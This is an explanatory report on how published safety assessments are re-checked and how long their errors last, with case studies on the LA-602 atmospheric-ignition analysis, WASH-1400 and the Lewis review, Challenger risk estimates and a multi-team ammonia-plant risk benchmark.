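# How published safety assessments of high-risk technologies are re-checked, and how long their errors last

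## What it means to re-check a safety assessment

A safety assessment is a written argument, based on evidence, about how likely or how severe the harm from a technology is. Reactor operators, aircraft makers, chemical companies and drug manufacturers write them. More recently, AI developers have written them too, as system cards that report a model's tests and safeguards at release. Some assessments are mostly prose and engineering judgement, while others rely on probabilistic risk assessment (also called quantitative risk assessment), which calculates accident frequency by combining the failure rates of components along possible accident sequences. The technique is about sixty years old. Rae, Alexander and McDermid recount in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (2014) that engineers on the Minuteman missile and the Boeing 747 already used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident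 back to the failures that could combine to cause it.

Most people who rely on a safety assessment had no part in writing it. Regulators use it to license a plant, governments use it to decide whether to accept a risk on the public's behalf, and engineers use it to choose between designs. Some keep using it for decades, while the machine ages and its owners modify it.

An independent re-check is an examination of a safety assessment by people who did not write it and do not answer to those who did. A colleague who repeats the calculations does useful work, but his check is not independent because he answers to the same managers.

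### Who holds the data

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety standards for nuclear facilities, describes the usual division of labour in *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities*. The facility's operator carries out and documents the assessment, someone verifies it independently, and the operator then submits it to the regulator for a licence. It makes sense to start with the operator, who knows the plant best and has the measurements. But the operator keeps those measurements, and a checker usually receives only the finished document.

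Drug companies run the trials of their own products, and regulators differ in how much of the underlying data they examine. Experts at the European Union's regulator, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), have worked mainly from clinical summaries and study reports, in a format that does not directly allow further analysis, according to *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials*. EMA can demand the underlying data at any time and reports that its experts have done so several times. In September 2022 it began a pilot, planned for about ten applications, in which companies submit the data at the start. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long worked differently. According to Endpoints News, it often presents itself as the only drug regulator in the world that examines individual patients' data.

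Even an official auditor may depend on the author for access to the raw data. In *EPA Good Laboratory Practice Program Regulatory Update*, Armstead (2026), of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), advises laboratories on how to prepare for an inspection of their pesticide studies. One step is to notify the study's sponsor and ask for all the raw data to be sent to the laboratory.

### Four depths of checking

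The shallowest check is to read the argument, which requires only the document. Rae and his co-authors, who have reviewed many risk assessments, describe an error that anyone could have caught by reading two sections of a report. In one section, the assessors called a hazard acceptable because of a safeguard and pointed to the other section for the details. There they had written that technical problems had forced the project to abandon the safeguard, and they proposed no replacement.

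A checker can also recalculate the result from the published inputs. The smallest failure probability that Rae and colleagues have seen in their own work is 1 in 10<sup>72</sup>, for a mechanical containment system with twelve restraining bolts. That figure would follow if each bolt failed once in a million demands and the assessor multiplied the twelve probabilities together. The multiplication is correct only if the failure of one bolt doesn't make the others more likely to fail. If a single cause, such as a bad batch of steel, makes all twelve bolts fail once in ten million demands, the system fails at least that often, and the published probability is too small by a factor of at least 10<sup>65</sup>. When a published probability is this small, the chance that the argument behind it is flawed is far greater than the probability itself. The checker therefore needs to test the assumption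 of independence as well as repeat the arithmetic, since accepting that assumption gives the same absurd number. Beer, whose review Rae and colleagues cite, confirmed shared causes in 11% of 609 aircraft accident and incident reports.

In a re-analysis, the checker works through the original data or model again instead of only reading the report. For the bolts, the checker would get the maker's test records and find out, for instance, whether the weak bolts came from one batch. FDA inspectors do something similar when they audit pesticide studies for EPA. FDA instructs them to determine whether the laboratory's final report accurately reflects the raw data.

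The fullest example comes from medicine. Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, listed 292 main studies behind recent EU drug approvals and drew 62 at random. One researcher asked the sponsors for the individual patient data and assembled a dossier for each trial. A second, who had not seen the published results, analysed the data following the trial's protocol. The first researcher and a third then compared the new results with the original ones. The team obtained data for 10 of the 62 trials, after a median wait of 253 days, and the original conclusions held in all 10.

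That result is encouraging for the ten trials that were reproduced. The study's figure of 16% reproduced counts the other 52 trials as failures because nobody outside could test them, so it measures access far more than accuracy. The ten also cannot be treated as representative of the rest, because sponsors may be more willing to share sound results.

Re-analysis carries over any errors made in the laboratory. If a technician loaded the bolts on a badly calibrated machine, every later calculation from those records will repeat the error. To avoid it, somebody has to run a new test by taking bolts from the same stock and pulling them until they break. This is the most expensive depth of re-checking and often the least available. Nobody can build a hundred copies of a reactor and run them for thirty years to count the accidents, so new tests are mostly done on components, and the safety of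 the whole system is calculated.

### Wrong, unsupported or concealed

A safety assessment is most clearly flawed when its conclusion is wrong, because the assessor has judged an unsafe system safe or a harmless one unsafe. But an assessment can also be flawed when its conclusion about safety is correct.

In other cases the conclusion is right, or may well be, but the support for it is inadequate. Rae and colleagues found a report whose authors concluded that all risks were tolerable because of the available safeguards, but discussed safeguards for only some of the hazards. The other hazards may have been tolerable too, but the assessors had not shown it.

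Concealing authorship or data is another, separate problem. A company's staff might draft a paper for outside academics to sign, or a sponsor might leave out an unfavourable study. The conclusion could still be correct, but readers would have trusted it because of a false belief about who wrote it or what evidence it rested on.

The type of flaw affects how it comes to light. An accident can expose a wrong conclusion. If the conclusion is right but poorly supported, no accident will occur to expose the flaw, so only a careful reader can find it. Detecting concealment usually requires someone who can see the private files.

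Poor record-keeping can prevent a re-check as completely as concealment does. Rae and colleagues rank flaws by how badly they undermine an assessment. An incomplete record is at the lowest and worst level, below wrong data and wrong logic, because without it a reviewer cannot tell whether the rest was done properly. At the next level up, the flaws outweigh the uncertainty that the assessor set out to measure. Above that, they distort the result but don't dominate it, and at the highest attainable level, competent people still disagree about the science. Rae and colleagues compared their list with nine published peer reviews and found all but two of the flaws in at least one review.

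### Lags and triggers

This report uses three terms to compare cases from different industries. The detection lag is the time from the publication of a flawed assessment, or from the start of an undetected fault, to its discovery. The correction lag is the time from the discovery of an error to its public correction, withdrawal or retraction. If the author hid something on purpose, discovery means discovery by someone else. The trigger is whatever exposed the error: a planned review, an accident, a lawsuit, an insider, an outsider or the author's own check. Suppose a company publishes a report in 2000, an outside engineer finds a mistake in it in 2006 and the company withdraws it in 2009. The detection lag is six years, the correction lag is three years and the trigger is an outsider.

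Nuclear regulators plan for both routine reviews and special reviews after major events. The IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* describes the two together as the primary means of ensuring safety. But waiting for events is a poor way to test claims about rare accidents. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a serious accident at a plant at one in a million per year. If the true chance were a thousand times higher, the plant would still have a 96% chance of running for forty years without a serious accident.

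Lags of known errors also mislead, because they always understate how long errors last. If ten flawed reports are published on the same day, critics might expose four of them within ten years, after 1, 2, 4 and 9 years. The mean detection lag of those four is 16 / 4 = 4 years, and a historian who knew only about them would conclude that errors last about that long. But the errors in the other six are still undetected after ten years. Because those six are more than half the group, the median lag for all ten reports exceeds ten years.

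A fairer calculation includes the time every report spent at risk of exposure. The four exposed reports contribute 16 years and the other six contribute 60, for a total of 76 years and four discoveries, or one discovery every 19 years. If the chance of exposure were the same every year, the mean detection lag would be 19 years and the median about 13.

Outside an invented example, nobody has the full list of ten flawed reports, because those whose errors have not been found look exactly like sound ones. Recent assessments make the bias worse, because a document published in 2025 cannot show a lag of more than two years by the end of 2026, whatever is wrong with it. If nobody in a field looks for errors, few lags will be recorded, and the field's record will seem clean.

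### Estimating what both reviewers missed

For a single document, two reviewers can partly overcome this by examining it separately and comparing their lists of flaws. For example, Reviewer A might find 12 flaws and Reviewer B 10, with 6 in common.

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **A found it** | 6 | 6 |
| **A missed it** | 4 | 4 (estimate) |

In this example, reviewer A finds 12 flaws and reviewer B finds 10, with 6 on both lists. A caught 6 of B's 10, which suggests that A catches about 60% of all the flaws. If A's 12 flaws are 60% of the total, the total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The two lists together contain 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain that neither reviewer found.

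Biologists use the same arithmetic, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked animals turn up in the next. Software engineers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. El Emam and Laitenberger later noted that little research had tested it with only two inspectors.

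The estimate assumes that a flaw A misses is no harder for B to find than any other. That assumption tends to fail when the reviewers trained in the same methods and read the same document. Suppose the report contains ten further flaws that can be detected only from the raw data, which neither reviewer has. Their counts are still 12, 10 and 6, and the estimate is still 20, but the true total is 30.

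A partial blind spot also makes the formula undercount. Suppose an assessment has 10 obvious flaws, each of which each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching, and 20 subtle ones, each with a 20% chance. On average, each reviewer finds 13 flaws, and about 9 of these are found by both. The formula then estimates roughly 19 flaws in total when there are 30, even though the reviewers never spoke to each other. Real assessments seem to have blind spots of this sort. Rae and colleagues often see assessors omit whole categories of cause, such as software, human error and maintenance, and a reviewer with the same habits will not notice the omission.

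Trials of the method mostly support this. In *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the estimates were substantially too low. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, which used real requirements documents from a student project, provides some evidence against it. The estimates there were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

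Overestimates also arise when the reviewers look for different things. Sellers, Mihaescu and colleagues (2022), in *Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings*, compared FDA and EMA inspections of the same 26 clinical trial sites. Inspectors found faults in the handling of the study drug at 23 sites, with both agencies finding them at 10, EMA alone at 9 and FDA alone at 4. The formula gives 19 × 14 / 10, or about 27 faulty sites, one more than the agencies visited. The two agencies work under different rules, which probably reduced the overlap. Two reviewers with similar training who read the same papers are more likely to miss the same flaws than to look for different ones, so the estimate of 4 unseen flaws is best read as a minimum.

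### How much anyone re-checks

Nobody appears to have measured what share of safety assessments in any field has been independently re-checked. Rae and colleagues searched for evidence on whether quantitative risk assessment works and found very little. They add that evidence for the value of expert review, the usual remedy, is also limited. In *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers likewise found that academics have studied the validity of these analyses far less than industry has used them.

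Some partial measures exist, nearly all from medicine and pesticides. Siebert and colleagues looked at three platforms through which drug companies share data from about 8,000 trials and found 88 published outputs, of which 3 were re-analyses. One of the three contradicted the original publication, and another suggested that the original had overstated the benefit. Access to data alone evidently does not produce re-checks. Part of the reason, according to *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data*, is that many shared datasets are never requested and academic incentives favour a high volume of publications.

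US regulators have inspected only a small share of the laboratories and clinical trial sites that produce safety data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits US federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Pesticide Safety* (2014) found that EPA inspected 51 to 80 laboratories a year in fiscal 2009–2013, or 4% to 6% of the estimated 1,400 whose studies supported pesticide applications. At that pace, inspecting every laboratory once would take 17 to 27 years, and an inspection does not re-check every study a laboratory has produced. The inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) estimated that FDA inspected 1% of clinical trial sites in fiscal 2000–2005. That figure is rough because FDA could not say how many sites there were, so the office estimated the total from a public registry of trials.

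## Nuclear weapons, reactors and the Space Shuttle, 1945–1986

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, three years before the first atomic bomb was exploded, the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues at a meeting in Berkeley that such a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The explosion would heat the surrounding air so much that nitrogen nuclei could fuse, and if each fusion released enough energy to cause another, the reaction would spread. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the physicists could not rule it out because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

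The first US bomb test, code-named Trinity, took place in July 1945. The full written assessment came a year later, when Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed the secret Los Alamos report LA-602.

They compared the rate at which hot nitrogen gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy as radiation. The nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which emit X-rays (bremsstrahlung) as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes and cannot heat more nitrogen. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out however hot the air was at the start.

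For each nitrogen nucleus, the rate of gain is

½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, and v is the speed at which two of them approach each other. The cross section, σ, is the effective target area one nucleus presents to another, and the brackets mean an average over all the speeds found at a given temperature. The factor of one half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei. The last term is the energy released by the most dangerous reaction, in which two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and helium.

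Konopinski, Marvin and Teller exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 million electronvolts, and they set the cross section at about 2 barns (a barn is 10<sup>-24</sup> square centimetres), as if nuclei fused whenever they touched. They called the ratio of energy losses to energy gains the safety factor. According to *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a walk-through on the forum LessWrong, the safety factor never falls below 1.6, and at lower temperatures the losses are thousands of times larger than the gains.

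A safety factor of 1.6 is a small margin, but it applies only at billions of degrees, and an entire sphere 57 metres in radius would have to be that hot. In a smaller sphere, the helium nuclei would escape before sharing their energy. Trinity heated air to only millions of degrees, and its energy was about 100 million times too small, according to the LessWrong walk-through. A larger sphere would also cool faster, because escaping X-rays would collide with hot electrons and carry off more energy.

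The three physicists acknowledged a remote chance that the air could burn in a more complicated way than they had modelled. They also thought that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. They called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* also highlights this passage.

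The further work began in secret in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the measurements mattered. The measured cross section was smaller than the one in LA-602, so the real safety margin was wider.

Those measurements tested the argument in a way that no explosion could. A bomb that fails to ignite the air shows only that this bomb did not create the necessary conditions. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test in 1961 showed the same for a bomb far larger than Trinity's, but not how close the air had come to igniting.

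Wiescher and Langanke date the declassification of LA-602 to 1979, 33 years after its completion. By then the worry had resurfaced in public after an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). Also in 1979, Weaver and Wood published *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* in a physics journal. They considered detonations in which the hot gas and the radiation inside it have similar temperatures, and others in which the gas is much hotter than the radiation, and concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain either kind under any circumstances. Their work came from Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, so they had a stake in the conclusion, but publication allowed any physicist to check the argument.

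Later checks upheld LA-602's conclusion, so it has no detection lag. The wait for a check was less than a decade for physicists with security clearance and about 33 years for everyone else.

### From trees to an accident rate

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed only to show that energy losses always exceed gains. Nobody can show that a reactor core will never melt, so it is more useful to ask how often one will. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published an upper bound on the damage from a large reactor accident, but its experts did not think anyone could estimate the probability of such an accident.

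The AEC both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. In August 1972 it told Congress that it had begun a new study to inform changes to the Price-Anderson Act, the law that limits the industry's liability for accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an AEC official named Hanauer questioned whether the method was ready: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

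In April 1974 the AEC circulated a draft of the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, announced the final version on 30 October that year.

Rasmussen's team had to calculate the rate of core melts because none had occurred in the largest commercial reactors, which had run for about 300 reactor-years in total. If the true rate were 1 in 100 per reactor-year, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no melts in that time, so the record was evidence against much higher rates. It was too short to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million.

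The team's method breaks the accident into pieces for which data exist. It uses two kinds of diagram, which Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) describe in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. An event tree starts with one mishap, such as a broken pipe, and follows it forward in time, branching wherever a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree works backward from one failure to its causes. Its branches meet at "and" gates, where every cause must occur, and "or" gates, where any one is enough.

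Suppose a pipe breaks in a reactor once in 1,000 years. To prevent a meltdown, one system must inject water and another must then carry away the heat. The injection system has two pumps, either of which can supply enough water. Each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. Both feed through a single valve, which sticks shut once in 10,000 attempts.

The fault tree for the injection system has an "and" gate for the pumps, since both must fail, and an "or" gate that joins the pair to the valve. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The valve adds another 1 in 10,000, so injection fails about twice in 10,000 attempts. If a similar tree gives 3 in 10,000 for heat removal, the event tree's two paths to a core melt have a combined chance of about 5 in 10,000 for each broken pipe. Since a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, a broken pipe leads to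 a core melt in this reactor about once in two million years.

A real study does this for many starting events and adds up the results. A real plant has too many possible sequences, perhaps billions, to follow them all, so the analysts must choose which ones to keep, and they can never prove that the list is complete. Some events also don't fit the diagrams well. A valve can leak instead of sticking open or shut, and a fire can vary in size and burn for minutes or hours.

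### When failures share a cause

As with the twelve restraining bolts, the weakest step in the example is multiplying the failure probabilities. Two identical pumps may both fail for the same reason: they may have the same design fault or stand in the same flooded room, or the same mechanic may have serviced both.

Suppose one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps. The shared cause alone gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that both fail, and independent failures add very little. The total chance is about eleven times the figure obtained by multiplying the two pumps' individual failure probabilities.

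| Outcomes per million reactor-years | Pumps fail independently | One pump failure in ten is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems work, core intact | 999.5 | 998.5 |
| Injection works, heat removal fails, core melts | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Injection fails, core melts | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| All core melts | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The core-melt rate triples, and would have risen more if heat removal had not already contributed over half of the original risk. The effect on design decisions is even larger. If the owner installs a third identical pump, the simple multiplication gives a 100-fold drop in the chance that all the pumps fail together. But if the shared causes also disable the third pump, that chance drops only from about 1.08 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

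Rasmussen's team knew about common causes and tried to allow for them. They calculated one probability assuming that components fail independently and another assuming that failures are strongly linked. Then they took the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product.

Lewis and colleagues' main example was three neighbouring control rods, which operators push into the core to stop the chain reaction. The study's results fit a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for a single rod. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 10<sup>12</sup>. For the upper bound, the team assumed a 1% chance that all three rods fail whenever one does, which gives 1 in a million. The geometric mean of the two is 1 in a billion.

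That answer depends heavily on a lower bound nobody believes. An ordinary average of the same two bounds gives about 1 in 2 million, or 500 times the team's figure. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They found no reason to think the true value lay midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale, and they recommended publishing bounds instead of a single number when the data are this poor. Later exercises in which separate teams analysed the same plant showed how far such choices can move a result.

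The WASH-1400 estimate could also be compared with operating experience. During a test in Germany, operators of a US-designed reactor had found that its scram system, which inserts the rods in an emergency, did not work. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years, or about 1.5 in 1,000 per year. If operators test the system monthly, a fault goes undetected for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system won't work when needed is about 6 in 100,000. The WASH-1400 estimate was four to five times lower. One event is very little evidence, but it involved a whole scram system, so using it doesn't require guessing how strongly the rods' failures are linked.

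### The Lewis review

The NRC published WASH-1400 with great confidence. In its press release, it put the chance that a person living near a nuclear plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. It also said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

A 1975 American Physical Society study of reactor safety, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, had already faulted the draft's treatment of long-term radiation doses. The AEC and NRC received more than 1,800 pages of comments on the draft, and the WASH-1400 team published its replies as an appendix, the *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975). The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, criticized the final version in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). Among other things, it objected to how the study had handled quality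 assurance, the inspections and records meant to show that plants match their designs.

The official re-check began when Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings over WASH-1400, particularly its executive summary. In response, the NRC set up a review group in July 1977, led by Lewis. The group was to clarify what the study had and had not achieved, assess the outside comments and the replies to them, and advise whether regulators should use such methods.

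Its seven members came from universities, national laboratories, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electric utilities. Some had criticised the study and others had defended it. Lewis told the NRC's chairman that the commissioners had never tried to influence the result. But one member, Robert Budnitz, was in an awkward position because he became deputy director of the NRC's research office in August 1978, a month before the group submitted its report. Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, disclosed the appointment in a statement to Congress.

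The group had a year and the cooperation of the NRC's staff, the industry and the critics. Its members worked mainly from documents and testimony, and recalculated parts of the study without attempting a full re-analysis. The original calculations were hard even to follow, because the study's writing was so obscure that readers could seldom trace a number from start to finish.

Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, because they had no way to weigh the assumptions that exaggerated the risk against those that understated it. For example, the study's team exaggerated the risk by not accounting for operators improvising during an accident, as they had in a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The treatment of failures with a common cause was among the assumptions that understated it.

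Lewis and colleagues were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty. It gave its final probability as accurate to within a factor of 5, which they judged too small a range, but they could not produce a better figure in the time they had. Lewis said again on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the group had no reason to believe the study's risk estimate was too high or too low, but was sure that the uncertainty was understated.

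An analyst can get the median accident rate right and still expect far too few accidents by understating the uncertainty. The study reported the median of each probability distribution, the value as likely to be too high as too low, and usually assumed that the distribution was log-normal. A log-normal distribution has a long tail of high values, which pulls the mean, or expected rate, above the median. If the factor of 5 means that the true rate has a 5% chance of being more than five times the median, the mean is about 1.6 times the median. If the factor should have been 20, the mean is about five times the median.

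The judgement rested on several specific faults. The team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to about 100, without estimating how much uncertainty this added. One of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that cut the calculated chance of one kind of core melt by a factor of ten. Many other reactors lacked it in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978. For valves exposed to the Browns Ferry fire, the team had derived a curve of failure times from a single observed time. Lewis and colleagues were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little to the total risk as the team had concluded.

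Critics of the study were mostly looking for understated danger, but one error that had survived made reactors look more dangerous. To smooth out sharp differences between categories of radioactive release, the team had added to each category 10% of the probability of its neighbours. If a rare type of release was next to a common one, the addition could far exceed the original probability. Lewis and colleagues called the procedure "plain wrong" and said it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the risk.

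They were harsher about the executive summary, the only part that most politicians and members of the public read. It didn't convey the full consequences of a reactor accident or the uncertainty in the probabilities. Lewis told the commissioners that it was a public statement that reactors were safe, not a summary of the study, and that it should not have been attached to the report. The summary's contents page gives some support to that view, since it lists the question of whether a nuclear plant can explode like an atom bomb.

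The reviewers also criticized the study team for evading or failing to acknowledge some sound criticism from outside. But they sympathized with the NRC's staff, who had to find the expert comments among many that contained no evidence or analysis. Some of the staff had become so defensive that they were still arguing for the control-rod calculation years later.

The reviewers also rejected several criticisms of the study. Opponents had objected that many of its probabilities were only engineers' opinions. Lewis and colleagues replied that experienced people can estimate odds well, as racetrack bettors do, and that such estimates can be used if the analyst labels them and says where they apply. They made an exception for events with no track record, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting. Opponents had also complained that some of the data did not follow the log-normal curves drawn through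 them. The reviewers agreed that some of the fits were poor but doubted that this had changed any result by more than a factor of two or three.

Above all, Lewis and colleagues defended event trees and fault trees as applied logic, arguing that the trouble lay in the data and statistics that the WASH-1400 team had fed into them. A tree can show which failures matter most even when nobody knows the absolute rate. WASH-1400 had already proved useful in this way by tracing the largest share of the core-melt risk in pressurised-water reactors, one of the two main US designs, to a problem with check valves, which the affected plants had since dealt with. The study had also identified small leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human error as important causes of accidents, and Lewis and colleagues criticised the NRC for giving these causes too little attention. One member of the group, Frank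 von Hippel, was more sceptical of the method and doubted that it could ever give high confidence in a core-melt rate well below the limit set by experience.

EPRI held that the review contained little that its own 1975 assessments had not already covered. Its contractor, Science Applications, Inc., made the case in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which found broad agreement on nearly every issue. The contractor disagreed about the direction of the error, concluding that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and at most 4 times too low. It also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. That is hard to reconcile with another EPRI conclusion, cited in *WASH-1400* (1981), a comparison of the study with operating experience, that the uncertainty was perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly understated". The utilities had an interest in low estimates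 of risk, but their own contractor's figure for the error bars supports the Lewis group's main finding.

### The regulator's correction

The NRC accepted the findings on 18 January 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents reliable. It did not withdraw the study, and it supported wider use of the method where the data were good enough.

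The NRC also told its staff to send the Lewis report and the new policy statement to every known recipient of the study, in the United States and abroad, and to include both documents with any copy of the study or its summary they sent out from then on. The staff also had to review past licensing decisions to find out which ones had depended on the study's numbers.

The detection lag, measured from the final version, was two years and ten months, and the correction lag was a little over four months. The NRC convened its reviewers only after letters from Udall, an outsider. If EPRI is right that its 1975 assessments had already raised the main problems, detection came within about 20 months of the draft, and correction took at least three years. Experts had found the faults early, and most of the delay came before anyone with authority over the study acted on them.

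On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident began as a disturbance in normal operation. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had ranked these kinds of failure as important, and Lewis and colleagues had accused the NRC of neglecting them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the agency's website, credits the accident with rescuing WASH-1400 from irrelevance.

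The accident only partly restored the study's credibility, because a single accident could show that the study had identified the right weak points but not that its absolute probabilities were correct. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a draft of the successor study, which covered five plants. The commissioners asked for a formal peer review because they considered the study's credibility critical, according to the foreword to that NRC review.

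### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about the risk of the Space Shuttle by a factor of about a thousand. The disagreement became public after the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, and wrote a personal appendix to its report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management the very low ones.

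At management's estimated loss rate of 1 in 100,000 flights, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose one. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000 on management's figure and about 22% on the engineers'. One accident can't establish the true rate, but it is strong evidence against the lower estimate.

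Feynman also objected to how managers had used the idea of a safety factor. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In one case the erosion reached a third of the way to the ring's centre, and officials took this as a safety factor of three. But the designers had never intended the rings to erode at all, so the damage meant that the joint was not working properly. Without a sound model of the erosion, nobody could know how deep it would go on the next flight.

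The accident exposed management's risk estimate as wrong just under five years after the first Shuttle flight in April 1981. The commission's report corrected it publicly in June 1986, about four months after the accident. Engineers inside the programme already had much more realistic estimates, but it was the accident that prompted the correction.

About 25 years after the loss of *Challenger*, NASA analysts used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how dangerous the early flights had been. They included hazards discovered only later and put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 per flight. If they were right, even the engineers had underestimated the risk about tenfold, and NASA had a better than 90% chance of losing at least one Shuttle in its first 25 flights.

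## Chemical plants, colliders and biological laboratories, 1988–2012

NASA's managers kept their estimate of the Shuttle's risk until *Challenger* broke up. Over the next 25 years, researchers and official reviewers checked risk estimates for ammonia stores, particle colliders and disease laboratories before any accident had happened. They found disagreements as large as NASA's, and sometimes larger, but without an accident they often could not tell which estimate was more accurate.

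### Several teams, one ammonia plant

Around 1990 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the first of two benchmark exercises in which separate teams assessed the risk of the same ammonia store. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the nuclear safety department of Vinçotte, an inspection company, worked in one team with the chemical company Solvay, which understood the processes and how escaping chemicals spread. The aims were to compare methods, models and data, and to find out how large the uncertainties were and where they came from.

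The second exercise, called ASSURANCE, ran from May 1998 to April 2001. Seven teams from six countries took part, including Britain's safety regulator and the consulting firm Det Norske Veritas. The Joint Research Centre and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory compared the teams' answers. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reported the results.

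The plant kept up to 15,000 tonnes of liquid ammonia in a refrigerated tank at −33°C and another 1,000 tonnes in ten pressurised tanks. Ships, trucks and a pipeline supplied it. The plant was real, but its owners did not want anyone to identify it, so the organisers changed the surroundings and the weather in the description. They also invented a denser population nearby, because estimates of harm are least reliable at the low doses found far from a leak.

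Every team received the same documents and the same answers to questions, and could visit the site once. Each then used its own methods and failure data. The teams analysed accidents they chose themselves, plus eleven that all of them had to cover. Six teams calculated how often each accident would happen, and the seventh counted how many independent barriers would have to fail before it did.

For the eleven common accidents, the highest of the six frequency estimates was at least 12 times the lowest. The estimates differed most for a break in the arm that connects a truck to the plant, where the highest was about 25,000 times the lowest. At least one of those two estimates must be wrong by a factor of more than 150.

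Some of the differences between the teams' results had little to do with risk analysis. The teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres for the same 10-inch pipe. One team assumed that the pipe was in use for 8,000 hours a year, and another assumed 20. The organisers therefore fixed the pipe lengths, the hours of use and the number of deliveries, and asked the teams to calculate again.

| Accident | Highest ÷ lowest estimate, own assumptions | Highest ÷ lowest estimate, common assumptions |
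|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread in the teams' estimates as one to two orders of magnitude for everything except the truck's unloading arm. But in their own figures, the ship's arm and the truck's tank are also well outside that range. The spread for the truck's tank grew twentyfold because one team raised its estimate by a factor of more than 600.

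The remaining differences came mostly from the analysts' own choices, which Lauridsen and colleagues call "operational" uncertainty. Teams used different databases of failure rates, or took different numbers from the same one. They also disagreed about which causes to count. One team split the failure of the truck's unloading arm into four causes but could find data for only one, a mechanical break in the arm. It had to guess the rates for the other three, which were a truck moving while still connected, a defective flange and a badly fitted flange. Those guesses accounted for most of the team's estimate of about 2 failures in 1,000 years.

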